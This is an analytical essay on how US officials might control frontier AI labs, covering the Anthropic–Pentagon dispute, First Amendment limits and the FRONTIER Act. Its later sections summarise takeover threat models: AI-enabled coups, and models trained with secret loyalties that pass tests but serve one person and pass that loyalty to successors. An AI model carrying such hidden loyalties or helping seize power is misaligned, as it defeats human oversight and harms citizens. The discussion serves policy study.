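The United States already has a policy on what some AI models should say. In July 2025 Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that directs agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. One of its examples is a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures when asked for pictures of them. Google's Gemini had made such mistakes in 2024, and Google had acknowledged them.

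The order itself isn't neutral, however. It names diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that distorts answers but gives no example from the political right, so a vendor would learn which kind of bias the administration was most likely to complain about.

Its legal reach is much narrower than its title suggests. It covers models that agencies buy, and says the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market. The Office of Management and Budget's December 2025 guidance mostly requires vendors to provide documents, such as a summary of the model's training and limits, and to give users a way to report bad answers. Agencies can also ask for details of system prompts and the results of bias tests. A vendor that breaks the contract's neutrality terms and doesn't fix the problem can lose the contract and may have to pay for removing the model.

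The effect on users outside the federal government depends on how a lab complies. Giving federal users a different system prompt costs little, but training a separate model for them is expensive. If Lab A complied by changing how it trained its main model, its other customers would get the new answers too. OpenAI and Anthropic both published tests of political bias in autumn 2025. They may have been responding to the order, but both also had commercial reasons to want users across the political spectrum to trust their models.

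That same July, Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta because chatbots had ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. He suggested that the companies might be deceiving consumers and demanded internal documents. A ranking of presidents is a political opinion, so his letter was much closer to an attempt at censorship than the federal order was. Bailey had no power over the companies' next releases, and they would find the same complaint harder to ignore if it came from an official who could block a release.

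### CAISSI and the White House

CAISSI would probably advise on any federal veto, so its independence matters. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that administration officials told the centre in June 2026 to stop publishing its model reviews while agencies carried out Trump's new executive order on early access to models. A month earlier, Loesel had recommended the centre's voluntary testing as a safer alternative to a White House review.

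In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, who runs its science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. In November, the Associated Press reported that CAISSI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, citing two anonymous former government officials. Its story, carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), added that the centre still wasn't publishing its research and hadn't had a permanent director since the last one resigned after a few months.

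There is an innocent explanation for the closer ties. The commerce secretary already answers to the president, so CAISSI never had much legal independence to lose. Some people think being closer to the White House could bring it more attention and money. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Critics quoted by the Associated Press also feared that officials might soften the centre's findings to please the technology industry, which is a different concern from flattering chatbots. Neither they nor the former officials claimed to know of anyone changing a finding.

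The end of published test results is more worrying than the new reporting line. Unless CAISSI publishes the results behind a delay, outsiders can't tell whether a lab was delayed because its model failed a biology test or because the lab angered the president. Informal reporting also leaves fewer records for Congress or a court to examine later.

In 2020 the Trump administration did something similar at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency. It placed political appointees in the agency's Atlanta headquarters, and officials told the Associated Press (2020) that two of them were there to report internal business to Washington. Presidents have always chosen the agency's director, but earlier administrations had kept overtly political appointees in Washington.

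### Attacks on evaluators

Private evaluators could provide a check on CAISSI, but they have come under political attack too. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that critics had singled out some of them, including people at METR, for ties to AI companies and to effective altruism. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members worry about catastrophic risk. Some White House officials and AI executives also thought existing evaluators were too close to the leading labs.

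One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. In response to the complaint about ties to labs, METR said that Christiano joined after the investigation ended and that METR takes no money from frontier labs. The conflict therefore looks modest, but an official choosing investigators could reasonably ask about it.

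Membership of a movement is different, because if officials could reject an evaluator for holding the wrong beliefs about AI, the remaining evaluators would have a reason to hide their own. Curi reported criticism but no government bans. But people who approve a security committee's members or choose a lab's monitors could turn the same criticism into a hiring rule without having to explain each rejection.

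### What the First Amendment forbids

The First Amendment generally stops the government from punishing or suppressing speech because of its viewpoint. Two recent Supreme Court decisions would support Lab A, but it would still have trouble using them to challenge government pressure applied in a private phone call.

*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) concerned Florida and Texas laws that limited how large social media companies could remove or rank posts. The Court sent both cases back to lower courts for more analysis. But a majority said that choosing and arranging other people's posts can be expressive, like editing a newspaper, and that a state can't interfere with those choices just to create what it considers a better balance of views. If the same principle covers a chatbot, the Commerce Secretary couldn't order Lab A to make its model more favourable to the president.

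*NRA v. Vullo* (2024) concerned government pressure without a formal order. The National Rifle Association (NRA) alleged that Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, had told the insurer Lloyd's that she would overlook unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the NRA could pursue its claim, because officials can't coerce a private company into punishing someone else's speech. Officials may still criticize and persuade. To decide whether an official coerced a company, courts consider the official's wording and power over the company, whether the company saw a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences for refusing.

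His boss's power to hold up the model suggests that the aide's call to Lab A was coercive, but the aide made no request and mentioned no consequences. Lab A's users would also never hear about the call, whereas the NRA knew what Vullo had allegedly done. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Court threw out a claim that federal officials had pressured social media companies to remove posts, because the plaintiffs hadn't shown that the officials were likely to have caused their injuries. Lab A would be the best plaintiff, but it would have to sue the officials who decide on its next model. Even if it proved its case, it might not receive damages. In 2025 an appeals court found Vullo immune from damages because the law hadn't been clear enough when she acted.

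Government pressure is even harder to prove when it comes from inside the company. A judge can recognize a government official threatening a private business, but a designated director telling colleagues that the model is too rude about the president looks like part of an ordinary conversation about the product. To challenge the director's refusal of consent as government action, the lab would need evidence that the director was carrying out an official's wishes.

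Courts also haven't settled whether a model's answers are protected speech. Lab A can argue that it writes detailed rules about its model's values and tone, and that training the model to follow them is an editorial choice. It can also point to its users' right to receive information. The government can reply that nobody at Lab A writes, reads or necessarily agrees with a particular answer. In *Moody*, Justice Barrett raised a similar doubt about a platform that leaves decisions about hateful posts to an AI system. In May 2025, in a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold at that stage that the output of Character.AI's chatbot was speech.

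I think Lab A has the better argument when officials object to an opinion, because they are treating the answer as a message. Its argument is weaker when they object to a working recipe for a weapon. But a lab's lawyers couldn't promise either result.

The government has more freedom when it spends its own money. It can choose the style of a chatbot for federal employees, just as it can choose what goes on its own websites. But it can't use a contract to control what the supplier says elsewhere. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made groups receiving federal money to fight HIV adopt a policy against prostitution. A contract term requiring neutrality could raise the same problem if it forced Lab A to retrain the model it sells to everyone.

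Courts have been more willing to accept controls when a foreign adversary is involved. A federal appeals court upheld the law forcing ByteDance to sell TikTok partly because the Chinese government might manipulate what Americans saw. The Supreme Court also upheld it in January 2025, but relied on the danger to users' data. An official who disliked an American lab's answers would have neither justification.

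### A borderline request about biology

Some rules about what models say are legitimate safety rules. Few people think a chatbot should give strangers instructions for making a virus spread more easily, and a government that asks a lab to block such instructions isn't taking sides in politics. Cases are harder when the same answer contains both dangerous details and an opinion the government dislikes.

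Suppose an epidemic has killed thousands of people, and some scientists suspect that it began in an American laboratory with federal funding. Lab A's model explains the evidence and often concludes that an accident was likely. An official asks Lab A to stop the model from discussing the subject, because its explanations describe experiments that could help someone build a weapon. The official might be right about the danger and also be glad that the block would remove the conclusion about an accident.

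Lab A could separate the safety concern from any political one. It could take 200 sample answers, remove the conclusions, and ask biologists who haven't heard about the request which answers contain practical help for making a weapon. If they pick out 12, Lab A could train the model to leave out those details and keep everything else. That should satisfy the official if the concern was safety. If the official still wants the other 188 answers blocked, the lab has good reason to suspect a political motive.

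It could also reverse the conclusion. If the official would let the model describe the same experiments in an answer that clears the laboratory, the technical details aren't the problem. A court would probably see a ban on one conclusion as viewpoint discrimination, and the government almost always loses those cases. A narrow ban on the dangerous details would still restrict speech by its content, but the government would have a strong reason for it and a fair chance of winning.

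The strictness of a filter is harder to judge. Suppose Lab A's model gets a million biology questions a day, of which 100 are dangerous. One filter might block 95 of the dangerous questions and wrongly block 1% of the harmless ones, or about 10,000. A stricter filter might block 99 dangerous questions and 50,000 harmless ones. An official who sincerely thought that stopping four more dangerous questions justified the stricter filter could make the same request to Lab A as an official who preferred it because it also blocked awkward questions about the epidemic.

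### Would inside control make things worse?

Governments can already pressure a lab through contracts, investigations and export rules, as Anthropic and OpenAI found in June 2026. A law with clear limits might leave a lab less exposed to such pressure than it is now. But a permanent veto would be one that officials could use several times a year, and a slow approval would attract much less attention than the export letter Anthropic received, which was dramatic enough for the company to object in public.

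Private owners shape answers too, and the public has little say over how. In February 2025 users found that the instructions for xAI's chatbot, Grok, told it to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Trump spread misinformation. An xAI executive blamed an employee, and the company removed the line. Users could find the instruction because it was in the system prompt, which they could get Grok to repeat. A similar preference added through training would have been much harder for them to find. An honest monitor could find that kind of preference, so oversight might sometimes protect users from an owner's politics.

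The main difference is that an owner controls one company, while a government could pressure every company. People who don't trust Grok can switch to another chatbot, so xAI has some reason to be careful. Such competition may matter even under a government that censors heavily. *How Allowing a Little Bit of Dissent Helps Control Social Media* studied three Chinese live-streaming platforms after 30 unexpected and politically sensitive events. The largest platform censored more keywords than the smaller ones and complied faster on average. One assumption in the study's market model is that a platform that complies at once may lose users who want to avoid the censorship.

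If officials could delay only one lab, its users could switch to a rival whose answers hadn't changed. If every American frontier lab needed the same official's consent, those users might have to switch to a foreign or less capable model. Covering every lab would therefore make political pressure harder to escape, although it would also make a joint safety pause easier to check.

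## Could a government use inside control to turn a lab to its own ends?

An official who can decide what a lab's model does could have it read citizens' messages, identify the president's opponents, or help the president stay in office after losing an election. These are more serious abuses than getting the lab to soften its model's answers about tariffs, which would gain the official some good publicity. The best evidence of what happens when a lab refuses a government is Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the Pentagon, although the Pentagon had no board seat, shares or monitor at the company.

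### What Anthropic refused

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024. DCSA, the agency that runs FOCI arrangements, gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after vetting it for 18 months. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. Anthropic's terms let military users use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a person deciding each time.

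That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Dario Amodei told officials that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, and Anthropic argued that existing law wasn't written for the surveillance AI makes possible. For example, agencies can already lawfully buy a lot of commercial data about Americans, and a model could assemble it into a file on each person.

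The capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026 added to the distrust. Anthropic reportedly raised concerns about Claude's role in the operation with Palantir, a defence contractor. Emil Michael, the under secretary handling the negotiations, wrote that this made him doubt whether Anthropic would keep its software running. Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to Claude's use in the operation.

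### The government's response

On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the new terms. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that using Anthropic's products was dangerous and the second that the military needed them.

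Amodei refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. Within hours OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. Amodei told his staff that the deal's safeguards were "safety theater".

The government kept negotiating anyway. On March 4, a day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to agreeing on a contract. In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model, and by June the National Security Agency was reportedly using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*.

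### Two laws and two results

The Pentagon had used two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9.

| | First designation | Second designation |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A 2010 defence purchasing law | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who must pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington, DC |
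| Ruling | Set aside on August 27 | Upheld 2–1 on September 25 |
| Next step | The government was expected to appeal | Anthropic asked for a rehearing on October 13 |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures in March and ruled against most of them in August. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier. But she found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing them in public, and that they had given it no chance to respond first. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war, but the evidence showed that Anthropic couldn't access a model once the Pentagon had installed it.

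The Washington judges reached the opposite result under the broader law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the majority's reasoning that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the Pentagon will need new versions. Anthropic's motives might be noble, but they didn't matter because the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulation.

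Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant to cover deceptive sabotage, not a contractor that openly enforces its terms. She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between agreeing and being called a security threat.

On November 20, while the rehearing request was still pending, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which that court had reversed rulings for the executive branch. Meanwhile, the second designation stays in force.

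### How much a refusal is worth

Anthropic kept its two limits, and nobody forced it to train a model without them. Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act. Seventeen days after Anthropic sued, a court stopped the widest penalties, which the company had estimated could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. By then, more than 100 business customers had contacted the company with worries about the dispute.

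But the refusal did little to limit the government. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors, and he had a replacement by the end of the week. A single lab can keep its own model out of a surveillance program, but it can't stop the program if a rival with a similar model will take the work.

Anthropic also couldn't check whether the Pentagon was respecting the limits while the contract lasted. The limits were only contract terms, and the company couldn't see what military users typed. A refusal trained into the model is harder to get round, because it works even when the developer isn't watching. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, until Anthropic helped fix the problem. The refusals were a nuisance for a health agency, but the same mechanism could obstruct an illegal order.

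The Pentagon's position deserves more sympathy than its methods. Thayer (2026) objects in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier the military depends on "reserves control over lawful military uses". Michael said Anthropic had suggested that officials phone it in real time if they needed an exception to one of its limits. No commander would want to wait for a company's permission during an attack. Voters can also remove a president, but not Amodei.

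### If the government had been inside

One designated director out of nine couldn't have made Anthropic accept the Pentagon's terms. But he might have learned how far its managers would compromise, and if he had told the Pentagon, it could have bargained much harder. A careful board would have moved the discussion to a committee without him.

Even the equal split of board seats in the Sanders bill wouldn't have let the public directors overturn Anthropic's refusal directly, because a tied vote would have left the company's existing limits in place. But they could have blocked the company's budget or the chief executive's next contract until the managers gave in.

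A special share over releases would have given the government the most leverage. The Commerce Secretary could not have used it to rewrite the contract, but could have held back the next model while the Pentagon negotiated. Anthropic could afford to lose one customer, but losing permission to sell to anyone would have been much harder. At Lab A, where each day of delay costs about $50 million, a four-day delay would cost about as much as Anthropic's entire $200 million agreement.

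The same kind of share could in principle help a lab refuse a government demand. If Anthropic's charter had required outside consent to loosen its limits on surveillance, Amodei could have told Hegseth that he had no power to agree. But this would have achieved nothing if the Commerce Secretary held the share, because the Commerce Secretary answers to the same president as Hegseth.

A resident federal monitor might have helped Anthropic. The Pentagon's first justification rested on the fear that the company could secretly access military systems, and a monitor who knew how Anthropic delivered its models could have corrected that belief before anyone went to court. But the monitor could also have reported which managers were wavering.

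### Why rulers have needed other people

In April 2025, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organization Forethought argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. They start from the premise that rulers have always needed other people's help, such as soldiers to point the guns and clerks to process the arrests. If enough of them refuse, the attempt can fail.

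In South Korea, for example, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in December 2024 and sent troops to parliament. Many of the soldiers held back, and lawmakers got inside and voted the declaration down within about three hours.

AI could remove this limit by doing work, such as surveillance, that now depends on people who might refuse. In 1989 East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 full-time staff for 16 million people. At the same ratio, the United States would need nearly two million, and many of them would have doubts, talk to their families or leak documents. If a model could read one person's messages for a tenth of a cent a day, covering all 340 million Americans would cost about $124 million a year and need perhaps a few hundred staff.

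Davidson and colleagues describe three dangers. First, the leader of an institution could replace staff with AI systems that are loyal to him rather than to the law. Second, someone who controls training could give a model a secret loyalty, so that it behaves normally in tests but helps that person when it matters. If AI systems then build their successors, they could pass the loyalty on. Third, a few people could have exclusive access to a model much better than anyone else's at hacking, designing weapons or planning, and use it before others knew what it could do.

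A government with control inside a lab could demand a version of the lab's model for the president's office that doesn't refuse illegal orders. An official who supervised training could ask the lab to train a hidden loyalty into the model, and one with a veto over releases could keep the best model for the government.

This argument is stronger for surveillance than for force. A government would need many reliable robots or autonomous weapons to replace the soldiers who surround a parliament, but only a model, data and computers to read people's messages. AI might also make a coup harder. A model trained to obey the law could refuse illegal orders more consistently than a conscript who is afraid or whose family the president has threatened. This protection would depend on who decided what the model should refuse.

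### One project or several

In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Hadshar and Davidson considered the related question of whether the United States and its allies should merge their leading labs into one project. AGI means artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people at most mental work.

Merging the Western labs into one project would end the race between them, but it might frighten China into racing harder. One project would be easier to guard than several, but thieves would have more reason to attack it. Hadshar and Davidson were uncertain about the overall effect on both racing and security. They were more confident that a merger would concentrate power, because rival labs limit what any one of them can do with its models. They tentatively concluded that merging would be a mistake.

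The Pentagon dispute complicates this a little. The government could easily replace Anthropic because there were several competing labs. If there had been only one lab, its refusal would have been much harder to work around. But an official who got control of a sole lab would control every frontier model in the country, and its employees would have no comparable American lab to leave for.

The four tools could centralize decisions about the labs without merging them. If the Commerce Secretary held a special share in every lab, she could stop all of them from releasing models, even though they would still have separate owners and offices. The Cairo Review likewise argues that who decides on access, release and use matters more than who owns a lab.

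Employees still provide some protection. A government that took over a lab against its researchers' wishes could lose the people who make it valuable. The Cairo Review expects this risk to discourage even Beijing from outright takeovers. In March 2026, staff at OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, their competitor. This protection will weaken as AI does more of the research and labs depend less on their staff.

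### The danger from company leaders

A lab's own leaders are in some ways better placed to seize power than a president is. They see a new model first and decide who else may use it. They can run thousands of copies inside the company, out of public view, and a few trusted engineers could be enough to train a model to be secretly loyal to them. If the government then bought that model for its army, tax office and courts, the model would still be loyal to the lab's leaders.

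The Pentagon's general worry about hidden behaviour was therefore reasonable, though the Pentagon had no good evidence against Anthropic. By the end of the case, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. That shared risk is a reason to inspect every lab, including those that accept the Pentagon's terms.

Other checks on company leaders are weak, as OpenAI's board found when it dismissed Sam Altman in 2023. A chief executive can fire an employee who becomes suspicious or end an outside evaluator's access, but couldn't remove a federal monitor, who could also go to prosecutors. On this view, keeping the government out of labs would leave the most powerful technology in the country to a few unelected people. Davidson and colleagues also take the danger from company leaders seriously and want outsiders to check models for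 secret loyalties.

A chief executive has no army, police or prisons. To seize power, he would have to infiltrate the government, defeat it or build a force of his own, whereas a president already commands a force and mostly needs it to obey. That makes a president the more immediate danger with today's models. Company leaders could become the greater danger if a lab kept a far stronger model to itself for a year or more.

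A president and a lab's chief executive could also work together. The president might let the lab skip safety checks in return for private use of its best model, and the chief executive might accept to get ahead of rivals. A monitor who reported only to the White House would not protect against this and might even arrange it.

### Does the danger depend on who can give orders?

In principle, tools that only inform officials or let them block a lab's actions should be safer than tools that let them direct the lab. Suppose the president wants Lab A to build a system that ranks citizens by how likely they are to join a protest, and the lab's managers refuse.

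| Tool | What officials could do directly | How they could still push Lab A to build it |
|---|---|---|
| Resident monitor | Learn what Lab A's models can do | Tell the White House that a suitable model already exists, and who objects to using it |
| Security committee | Withhold consent to risky projects | Approve only members who favour the project, then hold up other work |
| One designated director | Argue and vote | Report on the managers' plans and weak points |
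| Special share | Refuse consent to listed decisions | Delay the next model until the managers agree |
| Majority of votes | Replace the board and, through it, the managers | No need, since the new managers can order the work |

The danger broadly follows this distinction. Only the majority owner can appoint managers who will build the system, and it could also dismiss engineers who refused. With every other tool, the managers can still refuse, and in Anthropic's case refusal delayed matters long enough for a judge to review them.

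A special share is the main exception. Formally, it only lets the government block decisions, but an official can use it to direct a company by trading consent for something else. A veto over selling the company comes up too rarely to give officials much to trade. A veto over decisions about new models would do the most to prevent an accident, but it would also be the easiest to misuse because those decisions are frequent.

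Information can also be dangerous, though here too the danger usually depends on the government having another power. A monitor might report that Lab A has an unreleased model that is good at tracking people. The report would be harmless if the government had no way of getting the model, but officials already have purchasing bans and export licences to bargain with. The monitor could also be the first person to find out that a lab had secretly agreed to build the ranking system.

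## Which safeguards could keep oversight apart from political control?

A law that lets officials veto new models needs rules about when they may do so, and those rules must hold even when the president wants to ignore them. The most detailed American attempt to write such rules is the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the July version of Representative Lori Trahan's bill, which she introduced with Republican Jay Obernolte.

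### How an emergency order would work

Under the July text, the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. This power would clearly cover Lab A's plan to use its new model in research.

The Secretary would start with a provisional order, which lapses after 45 days at most. Before issuing it, he must give the lab notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too imminent to allow that. The lab then has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days to hold it and decide. He must show the lab all the information he relied on and prove that adequate evidence supports the order. To keep the restrictions in place, he must issue a final order with written findings. The final order lasts 90 days, and he can renew it any number of times if he makes a new finding each time.

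A lab that ignored an order would face a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day for each violation. Lab A loses about $50 million for each day a release is late, so the fine might be cheaper than obeying. The threat of up to 10 years in prison for wilful violations would probably be a stronger deterrent.

The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, "including the President", to limit a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A lab could sue to stop an official who tried to do so any other way.

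Anthropic had none of these protections when the Commerce Department's letter arrived in June 2026. But they have a weak point in the first 45 days. The Secretary, or a hearing officer he picks, decides whether the Secretary has met his own burden of proof, and no court can review the facts until he issues a final order. A 45-day delay to a release would cost Lab A $2.25 billion. A Secretary who wanted a concession could issue a provisional order with little evidence and let it lapse, and no judge would review it. He couldn't repeat the order on the same facts, but one order might be enough to get the concession.

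Courts could still hear a claim that the emergency section, or the Secretary's authority under the act, is unconstitutional. That wording may not help a lab that accepts the law as constitutional but says the Secretary used it to punish the lab for opinions in its model's output.

The July bill went to committee on July 23, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and these details may change. Targeted News Service reported that Trahan released a summary of a revised version on November 19, with the full text to follow. Hashim and colleagues note that Obernolte is not formally on the new bill.

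### Limiting the reasons

A closed list of purposes stops officials from using a safety power for something else, such as keeping a steel plant open. The July bill's list is fairly tight. It covers only risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have given help with a weapon that isn't publicly available, escaped someone's control, or carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

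The bill doesn't count information that people can already find in much the same form elsewhere. That exclusion would help Lab A if an official called its answers about a suspected laboratory accident a weapons risk. But the bill's list of risks doesn't include surveillance of citizens, and the bill excludes risks from lawful federal activity, so this power wouldn't cover the uses of Claude that Anthropic refused to allow.

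A list of permitted reasons for intervening fails when an official cites a reason on the list but acts for a different one. For example, an official who dislikes a model's answers about tariffs could say he is worried about cyberattacks, and that risk may be real. The list therefore constrains officials only if they have to produce evidence for the reasons they cite.

A ban on using the power because of lawful viewpoints would deal with the hidden motive more directly. The July bill has no such ban, judging by Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary*, which covers all nine sections. An earlier draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, had a section on preventing censorship, but according to Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* of that draft, it only told the Commerce Secretary to study how the government pressures AI companies over content and to recommend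 laws that would give people redress against unlawful censorship. The section itself would not have let anyone sue. The study would also have come from the department that later sent Anthropic the June letter.

The First Amendment already forbids much of this pressure, but courts haven't settled whether a model's answers are speech, and officials are often immune from damages. A statute could fix both problems by expressly protecting lawful answers and making the government, rather than the official, liable for damages. It could also shift the burden of proof. If a lab showed that an official had complained about its model's opinions while a decision was pending, the government would have to prove it would have made the same decision anyway. Courts use a similar rule when a public employee says a manager fired him for speaking out.

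Even a strong ban can do little about managers who soften an answer because they guess that it will please somebody, since no official has done anything. Shortening the delay that managers fear is a better remedy, because it gives them less to gain by guessing.

### Reasons, judges and Congress

Written orders help protect labs from informal pressure, such as a phone call from an official. If a request has no force until an official signs it and gives reasons, the lab can show the order to a judge, and the official has to consider how it will read in public.

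The July bill makes any restriction imposed outside its procedure unenforceable. But when the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to approved customers, OpenAI agreed, so there was nothing to enforce. The bill's rule also covers only actions that officials justify by imminent catastrophic risk. An official could instead justify an export restriction by citing foreign spies, or a purchasing ban by citing the supplier's reliability, and a court would have to decide whether to believe him.

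Employees are often the only people who know about an informal request, so they need protection too. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the July bill gives whistleblowers no way to report a violation. The Great American AI Act draft would have given workers who suffered retaliation their jobs back and double their lost pay.

Courts can block an order that has no evidence behind it. Under the July bill, the federal district court in Washington would have to set a schedule within 10 days of a challenge to a final order, and could set the order aside if it was arbitrary or unlawful. The restrictions would normally stay in force while the case was pending. Judges tend to defer to officials on technical questions and national security, and they may see classified evidence that the lab can't answer. Courts would therefore be more reliable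 at stopping a Secretary who had no case than one who had a weak case and a bad motive.

It would do even less about favouritism. A president might tell the Secretary to leave a dangerous model alone because its owner had been helpful. The emergency section requires reasons for an order but not for a decision to do nothing, and since 1985 courts have generally refused to review an agency's choice not to enforce a law. A better bill would make the Secretary explain in writing why he rejected an evaluator's warning.

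Reports to Congress stop officials from using the power in secret. Under the July bill, four committees would receive every emergency order within three days, and a summary of all such actions at least twice a year. The public would see only redacted final orders, renewals and rescissions, so it might never read the provisional orders that no court can review. Committees can hold hearings and embarrass a Secretary, but they can't cancel an order. To do that, Congress would have to pass a new law, which the president could veto. A committee run by the president's party may not ask questions, so the law should send the reports to the senior member from each party.

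### Terms and expiry dates

Fixed terms make it harder to replace a monitor who has written an unwelcome report, while rotation keeps monitors from growing too close to a lab. But rotation can undermine fixed terms, because an official who controls the schedule can move that monitor early and call it routine. A rotation schedule set in advance by law would prevent this.

Expiry dates make officials justify a restriction again instead of leaving it in place out of habit. The July bill sets one for each order, but a Secretary who kept making new findings could hold a model back for years. A stricter test for each renewal would help, such as requiring evidence that the lab had failed to fix a named problem.

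Congress can also put an expiry date on the whole law. The draft Great American AI Act would have ended its override of state laws on AI development after three years. But a law with an expiry date may lapse because Congress is busy or because one side demands concessions in return for renewing it. Labs that disliked the law would only have to block the renewal vote to end it.

### Can a federal agency still be independent?

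For most of the past century, Congress tried to separate some regulators from politics by limiting the president's power to dismiss them. The president could dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission, for example, only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and the Supreme Court upheld that rule in 1935. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic commissioner, without claiming any of those grounds. Her challenge became *Trump v. Slaughter*.

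The Supreme Court's decision has made regulators less independent. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) describes the decision as a new constraint on federal agencies, alongside a 2024 ruling that ended judges' deference to agencies' readings of unclear laws. It predicts that the two rulings will significantly erode neutral technical oversight and that partisan influence over agencies will grow. The Sanders bill limits the removal of its commissioners to the same three grounds that were supposed to protect Slaughter, so they might not be able to defy a president.

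The Federal Reserve may be a special case. In May 2025, the Supreme Court issued an interim order that let Trump keep two officials at other agencies out of office while they sued. The order distinguished the Fed as a "uniquely structured, quasi-private entity" in the tradition of the first two Banks of the United States. It would be hard to argue that a new AI board belongs to that tradition.

But *Slaughter* was about dismissal, and most of the safeguards above don't depend on job security. Even if the president can fire the Secretary, Congress can list the permitted reasons, require written findings, set deadlines and send disputes to judges. Congress probably also has more room to give job protection to a monitor who only gathers facts, because that job is more like an ordinary federal employee's than that of an officer with power over companies. A sensible law would therefore protect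 the jobs of the people who collect information, and use courts and deadlines to restrain the official who acts on it.

### Other possible holders

A commission with several members would still have some value after *Slaughter*, because an official would have to win over a majority, and members who disagreed could publish a dissent. A limit on each party's share of the seats helps less than it seems to, because a president who can dismiss members can remove those from the other party and leave their seats empty.

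An industry body would be further from the White House. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis proposed a standards body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which brokerage firms fund and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises. Labs would submit models up to 30 days before release, and submission would eventually become a condition of selling them in the United States. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, cites a Bloomberg report that the White House was reviewing a similar plan within days of his proposal.

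The labs would be paying their own examiners, which is an obvious danger. Nguyen and colleagues compare this with the credit-rating agencies, which were paid by the companies they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA addresses the problem with a board on which public members outnumber industry members, though the public members can develop conflicts of interest over time. Nguyen and colleagues also propose dividing the work. Money from outside the industry would pay for writing the standards, labs would pay for shared testing tools, and public-interest institutions would run the tests. Intelligence officials could help refine the tests but wouldn't write them.

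A private regulator for AI modeled on FINRA couldn't be fully independent of the president. In 2024 a federal appeals court barred FINRA from expelling a brokerage firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because a private body probably can't make the final decision on whether a company stays in business. An AI regulator would need a government agency above it for the same reason, and the head of that agency would probably answer to the president. The arrangement would still put some distance between the White House and a lab, and it would create a written record.

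State attorneys general are the only holders on this list whom no president can dismiss or overrule by order. Voters elect most of them. The promises that California and Delaware obtained from OpenAI in 2025 bind the company whoever is president. But the two states had unusual leverage because a charity controlled OpenAI and wanted to restructure it, and attorneys general supervise what charities do with their assets. They would have no similar leverage over Lab A, which is an ordinary company. The promises also leave the decision about each model to OpenAI's own committee.

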